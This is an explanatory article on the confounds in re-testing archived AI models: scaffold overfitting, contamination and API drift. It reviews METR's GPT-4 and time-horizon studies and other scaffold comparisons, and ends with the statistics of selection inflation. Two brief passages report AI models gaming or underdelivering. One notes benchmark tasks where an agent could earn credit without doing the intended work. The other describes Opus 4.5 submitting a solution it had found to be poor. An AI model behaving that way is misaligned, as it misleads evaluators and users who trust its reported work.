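# Confounds when re-testing archived AI models: overfitted scaffolds, leaked test items and changed API models

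## What does re-testing an old AI model measure?

Evaluators measure what an AI model can do by giving it tasks and scoring the results. They usually publish the scores around the model's release and then turn to newer models. Some later return to a model that is two or three years old, equip it with current prompts, tools and agent software, and run the old tests again to learn what the first evaluation missed. An older model re-tested in this way is an archived model. Evaluators may run it from a saved copy or, if the provider still serves that version, through an API, the interface customers use to send requests to a model on the provider's machines.

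OpenAI released gpt-4-0613, a version of its language model GPT-4, in June 2023. Suppose an evaluator gave it 100 programming tasks that autumn, with a short prompt and command-line access, and it solved 20. In July 2026, a second evaluator gives it the same tasks with the best agent software then available, and it solves 35. These scores are hypothetical, but real score gains are also hard to interpret. The extra 15 points may reflect ability that the model had in 2023 but nobody had brought out. They may also come from agent software fitted to those 100 tasks, answers that have leaked since 2023, or a change in what the API serves under the name gpt-4-0613.

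### Weights, names and scaffolds

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and they determine what the model computes from a given input. Developers usually train in two stages. Pre-training on a large body of text takes months and produces a base model, which predicts text. Post-training then adjusts the weights so that the model follows instructions. Two versions of a product can therefore share their pre-training and still be different models. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, relied on this shared pre-training when it compared the GPT-4 base model with the versions of March and June 2023. It left out GPT-4 Turbo, which probably had a different base model, because it could not have attributed the differences to post-training alone.

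Anyone with the weights, the code and the settings can run the same model again. OpenAI has not released GPT-4's weights, so outside evaluators can identify the model only by its name. The name gpt-4-0613 refers to a snapshot, a dated version under a fixed name. Plain gpt-4 is an alias, an undated name that the provider can point to a new version. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its page of announced retirements, lists the two names as one entry with a shutdown date of 23 October 2026. But in the spring of 2023, customers in *I got the GPT-4 API*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, requested gpt-4 and received gpt-4-0314, the March snapshot. If an evaluator wrote only "gpt-4" in a report that year, anyone repeating the test has two candidate snapshots, and OpenAI shut down one of them, gpt-4-0314, on 26 March 2026. OpenAI still uses moving aliases. Its *Changelog* records new models behind the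 name chat-latest on 7 October and 24 November 2026.

The serving stack sits between the weights and the user. It is the software and settings that determine numerical precision, sampling (how the system picks each next word from the model's probabilities), any hidden system prompt, and which machine or model handles a request. On the user's side of the API, there is usually a scaffold, the set of prompts, tools, memory and control code that turns a model into an agent. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) lists much the same parts and calls the whole a harness, as many papers do. METR describes a loop in which the scaffold repeatedly lets the model choose between taking an action with a tool and writing a step of reasoning.

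Scaffolds vary in how much they add to a model. The simplest of the four that METR built had a short prompt and two tools, one for the command line and one for running Python code. The most elaborate had the model generate eight candidate actions at every step and kept the one scored highest by a second model, which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings. Elicitation is the broader term for getting a model to show what it can do, whether by prompting, tools, extra computation or fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples). Fine-tuning produces new weights, so if only the later of two tests used it, the evaluator has compared two different models.

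### Capability and behaviour

Re-testing an old model measures its behaviour, which is what it does under one particular prompt and scaffold. Evaluators want to know its capability, meaning what it could do with some feasible prompt or tool. This distinction is central to *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an essay from the 2023 dispute over whether GPT-4 had declined. According to the essay, a model gets its capabilities from pre-training, and the cheaper and more frequent fine-tuning can bring them out or suppress them, so behaviour may change a lot while capability stays roughly the same.

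*ReCreate* (2026) reports one base model's results on software issues under five human-designed scaffolds. The model solved 147 issues with the best scaffold and 184 with at least one of the five, but only 52 with all five. An evaluator who used only the best scaffold would have recorded 37 failures on issues that the same model solved with another scaffold. Some of those 37 may be due to luck, because five runs with a single scaffold would probably also solve more issues in total than any one run. But luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the model solved so few issues with all five scaffolds.

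The definition of "feasible" needs some limits. If a prompt contains the answer, a correct response doesn't show that the model has the skill. A program that emits random text will eventually produce any correct solution, so success has to be regular across many tasks of a kind. The definition also needs to limit the effort spent on elicitation. In the elicitation guidelines that accompany its GPT-4 study, METR (2024) aims at the capabilities that a moderate amount of further work is likely to reach. METR concedes that another team could try a hundred strategies and find one with a large effect, but evaluators need only declare that they know of no easy strategy that would do this.

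A test score is a lower bound on a model's capability, not an upper bound. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) concludes that a provider should publish its capability results as lower bounds, together with the elicitation conditions. A re-test can raise the bound. The bound is valid only if the successes are genuine, because a solution copied from a leaked answer key doesn't show that the model can solve the task.

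Re-testers also need to separate spurious failures from real ones. METR's guidelines give the example of agent code that accidentally cuts off the task instructions as a spurious failure, and faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept as a real one. A re-test that restores the missing instructions corrects the measurement, since the model was just as capable before. METR calls its categories informed guesses and had not yet tested them in a full evaluation. In practice, the two kinds of failure will often be hard to tell apart.

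### Why evaluators go back

One purpose of re-testing is to audit the original evaluation. In its guidelines, METR asks evaluators to declare that another team would be unlikely to improve much on their test score, and recommends having another team try afterwards, to check the declaration. Re-testing an archived model is such a check, but the second team's advantage in tools grows with the years. In the GPT-4 example, the second team has software that nobody had in 2023. If that team scores 15 points higher and the gain is genuine, the first score was too low an estimate of what the model could do. Whether the first evaluators were careless depends on what they could have tried at the time.

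Developers and regulators can use the same number to plan ahead. A model that seems safe on release may become more dangerous as users, or thieves who stole its weights, find better ways to run it. Epoch AI's *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023) surveyed such improvements and expressed each as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase pre-training compute to get the same rise in score. Gains were typically between 5 and 30, while the one-off cost of the improvement was always under a tenth of the cost of pre-training and often under a thousandth. Epoch AI therefore wants safety policies to include a "safety buffer" for later enhancements, and METR's example protocol adds a safety margin for the same reason. Re-tests of old models provide data on past improvements that can help estimate how large the margin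 should be.

That history may not carry over to new models. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* reports results consistent with the hypothesis that stronger models increasingly work out useful procedures themselves and so gain less from a developer's scaffold. In the same experiments, control code written for the benchmark still raised scores, including those of the recent GPT-5.6 Sol. A margin derived from GPT-4 could be too wide for a current model, or too narrow if newer models make better use of good tools.

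Re-tests also help show how much progress comes from better models and how much from better scaffolds. A leaderboard typically gives one accuracy figure per agent, so when a 2026 model in a 2026 scaffold beats a 2023 model in a 2023 scaffold, the difference combines both advances. Running the old model in the new scaffold is a way to separate them. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) does this systematically with its framework, Corral, which crosses models with scaffolds on a fixed set of tasks so that each contribution can be measured directly.

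*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) is more doubtful that the contributions can be separated so neatly. It ran three models, each in three of four scaffolds, on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce the computations behind published research. The scaffold affected how a model worked as well as how often it succeeded. GPT-5.4's rate of reading material by vision, for example, was 1% in one scaffold and 56% in another. For two of the models, every task was solvable in at least one scaffold. If scaffolds and models interact like this, a crossed design still gives valid comparisons within each row, but no single number describes the scaffold's contribution across models. The 15 points in the example would be what the new software adds to gpt-4-0613, and another model might gain 40 points or none.

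### A score has four arguments

All this is easier to keep straight with a little notation. Write a score as

S(model, scaffold, tasks, grader).

The model is whatever answers under the given name on the day of the test, so an API model includes its serving stack. The scaffold includes the limits on tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) and on attempts. The grader is the program or person that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the measured rate of harmful output depends not only on the model but also on how testers try to elicit it, how they score it, which threat they assume and how they sample. A change in any of these changes the rate even when the model stays the same.

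The re-elicitation gain is the later score minus the original one:

gain = S(model₂₀₂₆, scaffold₂₀₂₆, tasks₂₀₂₆, grader₂₀₂₆) − S(model₂₀₂₃, scaffold₂₀₂₃, tasks₂₀₂₃, grader₂₀₂₃).

Every argument carries a date, because any of them may have changed. Only when the model, the tasks and the grader are the same on both sides does the expression shrink to

gain = S(model, scaffold₂₀₂₆, tasks, grader) − S(model, scaffold₂₀₂₃, tasks, grader),

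and only then is the scaffold the sole difference between the two tests.

METR's study comes close to this clean case, though it compared scaffolds within one study and not across years. On 195 tasks, gpt-4-0613 scored 30% in the plainest scaffold and 38% in the most elaborate (each ±6 points), and METR did not find the difference statistically significant. When METR kept the plain scaffold and switched from the raw GPT-4 to the June version, the score rose from 5% to 30%, although the scaffold was not quite constant because the raw model needed a prompt with worked examples. Changing the model can therefore affect the score far more than the scaffold change whose effect a re-test is meant to measure.

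Holding the arguments fixed requires knowing what they were, and published evaluations often omit them. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited academic papers that evaluate language models and found that only 18.4% of those they could read in full stated the date of the evaluation. Without that date, it may be impossible to tell which snapshot an alias in an old paper referred to. Reporting the scaffold matters as much. *DCAS* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's percentage score on a coding benchmark is incomplete until it specifies the scaffold and the test conventions.

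Equal arguments are still not enough. The 100 programming tasks matter as a sample of the much larger set of tasks that someone might want done. If the scaffold's builders spent months adjusting it to those 100 tasks, or if the solutions are now on the web, the score is no longer a fair estimate for the larger set, even though the task list is identical to the 2023 list and the notation shows no change. METR's comparison used held-out tasks, which had played no part in building or training its agents and which METR believed were also absent from the models' pre-training data.

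A higher score on an old model has three confounds. Scaffold overfitting means that a scaffold scores better on the tasks its builders tuned it on than on comparable new ones. Contamination means that test items or their answers reach the model or its scaffold through training data, prompts, memory or search. API drift is a change over time in how a model behaves under the same name, whatever the cause. For example, on 25 September 2026 OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna without renaming the models, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

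Each of these confounds can also hide a real gain. A scaffold suited to other tasks or newer models may lower an old model's score. In METR's study, two popular open-source agents did noticeably worse than the plainest scaffold with the same model, and every fine-tuned model in *DCAS* got worse in at least one scaffold that was not part of its training. If contamination had already inflated the original score, a real improvement has less room to show, and the old model may even seem to have declined on fresh tasks. Drift can cancel a gain. If the current serving stack lowers gpt-4-0613's score by ten points and the new scaffold raises it by ten, the re-test gives the same score as in 2023. Only a baseline rerun, which repeats the original test unchanged on the model as OpenAI serves it today, would show that anything had changed.

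## How much have newer scaffolds changed the scores of older models?

Evaluators seldom publish the comparison in the GPT-4 example, with a 2023 model, a 2026 scaffold and everything else unchanged. Most of the evidence comes from studies that put one model into several scaffolds at about the same time. In those studies, changing the scaffold has sometimes had no measurable effect and sometimes moved scores by up to about 30 percentage points, occasionally more. Scores have both risen and fallen. When METR re-tested two versions of GPT-4 in its latest update, both scored lower than before.

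### The first estimates

An early measure of such improvements was Epoch AI's compute-equivalent gain (2023), the amount of extra pre-training compute that would raise scores as much. Epoch AI's survey covered five kinds of technique: tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several candidate solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. Some techniques made each use of the model up to 100 times as expensive. These estimates are now mainly of historical interest. Scaffolds have become much more complex since 2023, as Gundlach, Brown and colleagues point out in *Just a Wrapper?* (2026). The conversion also needs figures for training compute, which are no longer public for most leading models, as Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues note in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025).

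METR's March 2024 study measured success rates directly. It ran the June 2023 version of GPT-4 in four scaffolds that roughly retraced METR's own development work over the previous year, so it resembles a small re-test of one model in an old scaffold and then in newer ones. Two scaffolds came between the plain one and the elaborate one described earlier. The first switched to OpenAI's chat format and its built-in syntax for calling tools. The second added tools for structured reasoning, file editing, web browsing and images, and made the agent more robust.

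The 195 tasks fell into 12 families, such as repairing a faulty server, building a small web service and cloning a simple game. GAIA (questions for a general assistant), GPQA (a difficult question-answering test) and a set of estimation problems together made up 55% of the score. To keep the tasks held out, METR excluded some that it had used while developing its agents, and it chose two hacking exercises that were newer than the models' pre-training data. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, by which point success rates had levelled off.

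OpenAI's post-training raised the plain agent's score from 5% to 30%, about as large an effect as switching METR's most elaborate agent from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. The year of scaffold work then added only 8 points. That gain was not statistically significant, but the true gain could have been anything from zero to about 16 points. Each score has a margin of error of 6 points, which gives a margin of about 8.5 points on the difference if the two scores are treated as independent.

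Some of the study's admitted biases make the gains look too large. The evaluators chose tasks whose difficulty would separate these particular agents, and they kept some task families only if an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo had some success on them. If half the tasks in a broader collection were impossible for every agent, an 8-point difference on the feasible half would be a 4-point difference overall. The raw model may also have been better than its 5% score suggests, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for it.

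Other biases work in the opposite direction. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's API, without full access to the weights, and it left several obvious techniques untried. Many of the tasks were also of a kind that OpenAI had probably already optimised for, so dangerous capabilities may have had more room for improvement. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has competently fine-tuned it for use as an agent, but it still expected substantial room for improvement to remain.

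### GPT-4 measured again in 2026

METR later adopted a different measure, the time horizon. METR times skilled people on its tasks, using estimates where it has no reliable timings, and then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%, so a model with a five-minute horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person five minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent runs.

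In January 2026, METR published revised estimates under the name Time Horizon 1.1. It had expanded the task suite from 170 to 228 tasks by adding 73 and removing 15, and had revised the definition, the estimate of human time, or both for another 53 tasks. The removals and revisions generally dealt with confusing descriptions, faulty scoring, or tasks on which an agent could easily earn credit without doing the intended work. METR also moved from Vivaria, software it had developed in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

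METR made new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models it had estimated before. Some of the rest were no longer publicly available, others had been too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed significant changes to the scaffold. The time horizons of both re-tested versions of GPT-4 fell. GPT-4 0314, from March 2023, went from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes (down 35%), and GPT-4 1106, from November 2023, went from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes (down 57%). The time horizons of all five newer models in METR's list of changes rose, including that of GPT-5, which went from 138 to 214 minutes.

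METR attributes these changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. The estimates are imprecise. The original confidence interval for GPT-4 1106 ran from 4.0 to 16.1 minutes, and the new estimate is just below it. The new software can't explain the change for GPT-4 0314, because the evaluators ran the new tasks on Vivaria before the model was retired. They didn't do this for GPT-4 1106, so the move from Vivaria to Inspect may have contributed to its larger fall.

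To find out how much the software mattered, METR ran five models on both systems with the old tasks and three of them with the new suite as well. These are the 50% time horizons of the three, in minutes:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

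On the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher on Vivaria. METR takes this as reasonable evidence that both models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts, and that for some reason the older scaffold suited them slightly better. The differences almost disappeared on the new tasks. GPT-4o, the oldest of the three models, did no better with the newer software on either set of tasks, and its horizon on the old tasks was about a third shorter than with Vivaria.

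The GPT-4o row also shows that it can be hard to divide a change between two causes. The horizon fell by 4.2 minutes between the first column and the last. Changing the tasks first attributes 3.2 of those minutes to the tasks and 1.0 to the software, while changing the software first reverses the shares. Nothing in the data favors either order. Much of this may be noise, since the interval around the first column's estimate runs from 4.2 to 18.1 minutes. But even with precise measurements, an evaluator who changes the scaffold and the tasks together faces the same ambiguity whenever the two effects interact.

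Changing old models' time horizons by a few minutes can noticeably change a trend. Lower estimates for the older models and higher ones for some recent models shortened the estimated doubling time of the horizon since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. In March, METR (2026) described a further correction to fix an error in its statistical model. This correction reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less.

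METR made Time Horizon 1.1 to measure recent models on more and longer tasks, not to improve GPT-4's performance. We therefore can't infer from its results what GPT-4 could do in a scaffold carefully adapted to it in 2026. The results do show that an old model's score can fall by a third or more in a re-test without any evidence that the model has become worse.

### How far a scaffold can move a score

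Later scaffolds greatly raised the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024, on SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark is a set of real issues from software projects that an agent has to fix. Pimpale and colleagues gave the October 2024 version of the model a deliberately simple scaffold with a command line, a Python shell, a file editor and a limit of 50 messages, and it fixed 33.1% of the issues. The best public scaffold known to use Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 62.2%. When Anthropic discussed the updated model's results on this benchmark in 2024, no model had passed 50%. Within months, outside developers had raised the record with an existing model.

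Better prompts and tools don't account for all of the 29 points. The best scaffolds typically also used more computation per issue, which may explain much of the difference. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab got 57.4% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with CodeMonkeys, a system designed to improve results by using more computation on each problem. The best scaffolds also often had separate prompts for finding the bug, writing tests and retrying, which suited this benchmark. In addition, the name "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" refers to two versions of the model. In the same simple scaffold, the June 2024 version scored 26.9%, about 6 points less than the October version.

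The gain from a better scaffold also seems to depend on how much effort developers have put into scaffolds for that benchmark. In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast SWE-bench scores for January 2026 of 54% with simple scaffolds and 87% with the best ones. For Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, they forecast 55% and 66%. They thought the gap was smaller because far less work had gone into scaffolds for Cybench. A large gain on a popular benchmark may therefore partly reflect how many people have tuned scaffolds for it, and might not carry over to new tasks.

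*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, compares SWE-bench scores across scaffolds and generations of models. GPT-4o scores between 23.2% and 38.8% depending on the scaffold, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet between 33.6% and 53.6%. Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 together range only from 73.2% to 77.6%, and a scaffold of about 100 lines of Python scores within a point of a far more elaborate one. Newer models may depend less on their scaffolds, but the scores come from different teams, and a model that already solves three quarters of the issues has less room to improve.

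A controlled experiment gives less support to the idea that scaffold effects are fading. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 GAIA questions, with three attempts at each. The first scaffold was ReAct, a single loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. In the second, a planner wrote the steps, an actor carried them out and a rater decided whether the answer was good enough. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan without tools and then carried it out in a fresh prompt. The study is a preprint by one independent researcher, who registered the hypotheses before collecting the data.

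On the 86 harder questions, known as Level 2, the success rates were as follows, in per cent, with every technical failure counted as a wrong answer:

| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Planner, then executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 | 43 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52 | 62 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56 | 70 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69 | 75 | 86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76 | 78 | 82 |

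Starace's headline result is larger than any gap in this table. Opus scored 56% in ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater, a difference of 28 points. That difference excludes attempts affected by an error in Anthropic's API, which occurred in 43 of Opus's 258 attempts in the second scaffold and none in ReAct. If all those attempts count as failures, the difference shrinks to 14 points, which is the more cautious estimate.

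The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor, so any comparison with ReAct reflects the tools as well as the structure of the loop. Comparing the other two with each other shows the effect of the structure more clearly. Gemini scored 11 points higher with the planner and executor, which plans everything in advance, than with the planner, actor and rater, but Haiku scored about 20 points lower. On the easier Level 1 questions, Haiku scored 23% with the planner and executor and 46% with each of the other scaffolds.

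Starace predicted that more capable models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. Among the three Anthropic models, this held on the easier questions but not on the harder ones. Excluding attempts affected by the API error, the gap between the best and worst scaffold on the easier questions was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, respectively. Perhaps strong models seem independent of their scaffolds mainly on tasks that are easy for them. If so, the narrow range for recent models on SWE-bench may not carry over to harder work.

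Gundlach and colleagues examined a broader set of results from 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The leaderboard reports both accuracy and cost, and runs many of its models in more than one scaffold. They used its general-purpose scaffold as the baseline and compared it mostly with scaffolds built for particular benchmarks. Most of the specialised scaffolds raised accuracy, though some did so only by using many more tokens. In the strongest cases, a specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. An evaluator with a fixed budget might therefore find a large gain that someone with unlimited money would not.

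On ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific tasks, the specialised scaffold made all the models more accurate and cheaper to run. On GAIA, switching scaffolds improved some models and harmed others. The rank correlation between the two GAIA leaderboards was only 0.17, which means that a randomly chosen pair of models had about a 58% chance of keeping the same relative order, compared with 50% if the rankings were unrelated.

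Gundlach and colleagues call their analysis a first pass, and Claude Opus did the data analysis under their guidance. They warn that the specialised scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks and that all the effects depend on the chosen baseline. They also had too little data over time to tell whether scaffolds have improved, which is what someone re-testing an archived model would most want to know. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports a more striking difference from the same leaderboard, nearly 48 points for a single model on a smaller version of SWE-bench Verified. That figure is a poor guide to the gain an evaluator should expect, because it is the largest of many differences.

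### When the scaffold doesn't suit the model

In February 2026, METR tested whether the coding agents that AI companies build around their own models get the best results. It compared Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with its own general scaffolds, using ReAct with Claude Opus 4.5 and Triframe with GPT-5. Triframe is more complicated than ReAct. Before each action, it uses one copy of the model to generate strategic advice, several others to propose actions, and further copies to rate the proposals.

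METR found no statistically significant difference between Claude Code and ReAct, or between Codex and Triframe. It repeatedly drew random samples from its results and recalculated the time horizons. Claude Code came out ahead of ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, and Codex came out ahead of Triframe in 14.5%, which leans towards Triframe. METR corrected runs in which the scoring code had rejected right answers over stray spaces or line breaks. It also tried Claude Code with four times as many tokens, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

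The transcripts suggest a reason for the result. Claude Code and Codex are mostly used interactively, by people who check the work as it goes, whereas METR's agents worked alone. GPT-5 ended many Codex runs with a report offering further help, although there was no user. In one Claude Code run, Opus 4.5 found at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor but submitted it anyway. The test was limited because METR's adaptations of the two products were still rough, and GPT-5-Codex, a version OpenAI made for coding, might have used Codex better than GPT-5 did.

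A general scaffold can also suit one model better than another. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct, while GPT-5 did better in Triframe. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), which tested agents on reusing neuroscience data, found that changing the scaffold had no significant effect on the Opus model's score but lowered the GPT model's.

*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found larger differences when it compared five recent models in four scaffolds on three benchmarks. It also tested Claude in Claude Code and GPT in Codex. On 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, a test of hard command-line work, Claude Opus 5 solved 57% in the OpenHands scaffold but only 30% in PI. GPT-6 Astra did better in PI, solving 60% compared with 49% in OpenHands. Each model ran each task only once per scaffold, so GPT's gain of seven tasks might be chance. Claude's loss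 of 17 tasks is less likely to be. Results for the companies' own products were also mixed, as Claude Code was the best scaffold for Claude on two of the three benchmarks, while Codex was never the best for GPT.

Li and colleagues traced some of the failures to particular design choices. OpenHands stops a run when the agent keeps repeating the same failed action. This rule ended 55 runs, including 48 in which Kimi K3 kept sending an edit command without the text to insert. Only one of the 55 runs earned any credit. PI sets no default time limit on commands, and 34 of its runs stalled on a final command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra usually set its own time limits, so it was well suited to PI's minimal support.

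Design choices like these matter for archived models because developers build a scaffold to guard against the failures they see in the models they have. According to *Harness-Zero* (2026), a scaffold written as code contains assumptions about how a model should act, and developers have to adapt it to each new model because those assumptions become outdated as capabilities change. Re-testing an archived model creates the reverse problem. A 2026 scaffold may rely on the model to set its own time limits, recover from errors or format tool calls correctly, and a 2023 model may do none of these reliably. Consistent with this, METR decided not to re-run GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, partly because its scaffold would have needed so much change.

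A model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, may be another obstacle. In Starace's experiment, the scaffolds sometimes accumulated more than the 200,000 tokens that Claude Haiku and Sonnet could accept. GPT-4-32k-0314, the March 2023 version that METR re-tested, could accept only about 32,000. A scaffold that keeps long records of earlier steps could fill that window before the model finished the task. Shortening the records would prevent this, but it might also remove information the model needed.

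There is little direct evidence that scaffolds built for recent models harm much older models. In the clearest case, GPT-4o did worse with Inspect than with an older system, but the difference almost vanished on the new tasks. Haiku 4.5 also did poorly with the planner and executor, but it is a small recent model rather than an old one. These experiments show that the same scaffold can help some models and hurt others. A scaffold built for recent models would probably often hurt a model from 2023, but these data are not enough to estimate how often.

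An average score can hide such harm. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) describes an optimised scaffold that raised the agent's overall first-attempt success rate but left it less able to solve harder problems. If the hardest tasks are the dangerous ones, an evaluator could report a higher overall score and still underestimate what the old model can do on them.

A fair re-test would adapt the new scaffold to the old model. METR does this for new models by choosing a scaffold and fixing spurious failures on a small set of development tasks before it runs a separate, larger test set. Starace notes that two to three engineer-weeks went into tuning scaffolds for two of the models in the original time-horizon paper, with lighter work on the others. An archived model may score poorly only because no one tuned the scaffold for it. Weeks of tuning would probably raise its score on the tuning tasks,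 but part of the improvement may be specific to those tasks.

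## How much of a tuned scaffold's gain survives on new tasks?

Developers tune a scaffold by running it on a set of tasks, reading the failures, and changing the prompts or the code. This usually raises the score on those tasks. A few studies from 2026 also tested the finished scaffold on tasks not used for tuning. Depending on the method and the model, all, some or none of the gain survived. A few tuned scaffolds did worse on new tasks than the plain ones they started from. The score on the tuning tasks was a poor predictor of the result on new ones.

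### How tuning fits a scaffold to its tasks

Suppose the second evaluator in the GPT-4 example first adapts the 2026 scaffold to gpt-4-0613, using the 100 programming tasks. The evaluator runs them all and reads the transcripts of the failures. In several runs the model gave up on a slow software installation, so the evaluator raises the time limit on commands. In two others the model misread the dates in a data file, so the evaluator adds a sentence to the prompt about checking date formats. The evaluator then runs the tasks again, keeps the changes if the score rises, and goes back to the remaining failures.

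The evaluator kept each change from these thirty rounds because the score on the 100 tasks went up, though none of the changes copied an answer into the scaffold. The longer time limit will probably help with other programming tasks too, but the sentence about dates will help only with tasks that involve dates. If none of the 100 tasks needed a piece of advice, the scaffold lacks it, even if many other tasks would need it. Some changes had no effect, and the evaluator kept them because the model got lucky in the rerun.

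A model can also do the tuning, by reading the transcripts and rewriting the scaffold. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, studied this on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks with automatic checks. In one set-up, the model adapted the scaffold to each task separately. For a task with a damaged database, it added a rule never to open the database before backing it up, which is good practice anywhere. For another, it noted which version of a proof assistant to install, which is useful for about one task. Wang, Zhu and colleagues judge that most of the edits recorded fixes for particular tasks rather than general strategies.

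Statisticians call this adaptive overfitting, because each new version depends on how earlier versions did on the same test items. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) applies a strict standard, under which a test set stops being a true test set once information from it reaches the person building the model.

### The best of twenty equal scaffolds

Choosing among scaffolds can inflate a score even if nobody reads a transcript. Suppose a team builds 20 scaffolds, runs each once on 89 tasks, and reports the best result. Suppose also that all 20 are equally good, so that each would solve half of a very large collection of such tasks. The standard error of one score, which is roughly its typical distance from the true value, is

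√(0.5 × 0.5 / 89) ≈ 0.053,

or 5.3 percentage points. If the errors are independent and roughly follow a normal distribution, the highest of 20 scores lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value. Since 1.87 × 5.3 is about 10, the team should expect its best scaffold to score about 60%. On new tasks, the same scaffold would score about 50%.

In practice the errors aren't independent, because all 20 scaffolds attempt the same tasks. If the 89 tasks happen to be easy, every score rises and no scaffold gains on the others. Many tasks also leave little room for chance. If the model always solves 30 of the 89, never solves another 30, and has an even chance on the remaining 29, the expected score is still 50%, but only those 29 tasks can separate the scaffolds. The spread of their scores shrinks to √(29 × 0.25) / 89, or 3.0 points, and the best of 20 should look about 5.7 points too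 good instead of 10. In general, if any two scaffolds' scores have correlation ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). In this example, ρ is about two thirds.

Running every scaffold four times and averaging the results would halve the 5.7 points, because it halves the random variation from individual runs. But reruns don't reduce the luck in which tasks were chosen. Two scaffolds may be equally good over all command-line work, while one is better at repairing servers and the other at processing data. If the 89 tasks include a lot of server repair, the first scaffold will probably score higher in every rerun, and the team would have to try new tasks to discover that it isn't better overall.

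Real scaffolds differ in quality, so the winner's lead is usually partly real and partly luck. Developers also write each version after seeing how the last one did, rather than writing all 20 in advance, so they can fit the quirks of the test set much more closely than blind selection would. The 10 points are therefore only a rough guide to how large the problem could be.

Large test sets make selection much less harmful. Machine learning test sets typically have at least 10,000 items, according to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021). With 10,000 items, the standard error in the example would be 0.5 points, and the best of 20 scaffolds would score less than one point too high.

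### A reusable test set, and the evidence from Kaggle

Developers can in principle consult one test set many times without overfitting to it. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed a program called Thresholdout that controls access to the held-out data, while the analyst uses a separate training set freely. To check a result, the program compares the result's average on the training set with its average on the held-out set. If the two differ by less than a small threshold (such as 0.01, plus random noise), the program returns the training average, so the analyst learns only that the two roughly agree. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out average with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. The program stops answering once the budget is gone.

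The method limits how much the analyst can learn about the held-out items. Dwork and colleagues also express this idea as a counting argument. If everything the analyst has learned from the held-out set fits into k bits, it can take at most 2ᵏ different values, so the chance of a misleading result grows by at most a factor of 2ᵏ. A count of solved tasks between 0 and 89 takes less than 7 bits, whereas a transcript may take many thousands. The bound is therefore much weaker for developers who tune by reading transcripts than for those who see only the total.

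Agent benchmarks are too small for the formal guarantee to be of much use. Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks and SWE-bench Verified has 500. For 20 scaffolds fixed in advance, a standard bound requires about 330 tasks to ensure, with 95% confidence, that all 20 scores are within 10 points of the truth. For 20 adaptive checks with the smallest possible budget, the theorem for Thresholdout requires over a million tasks, although its constants are loose and a less cautious analysis would require fewer. The practical lesson is to keep some tasks aside, test on them rarely, and look at as little of the result as possible.

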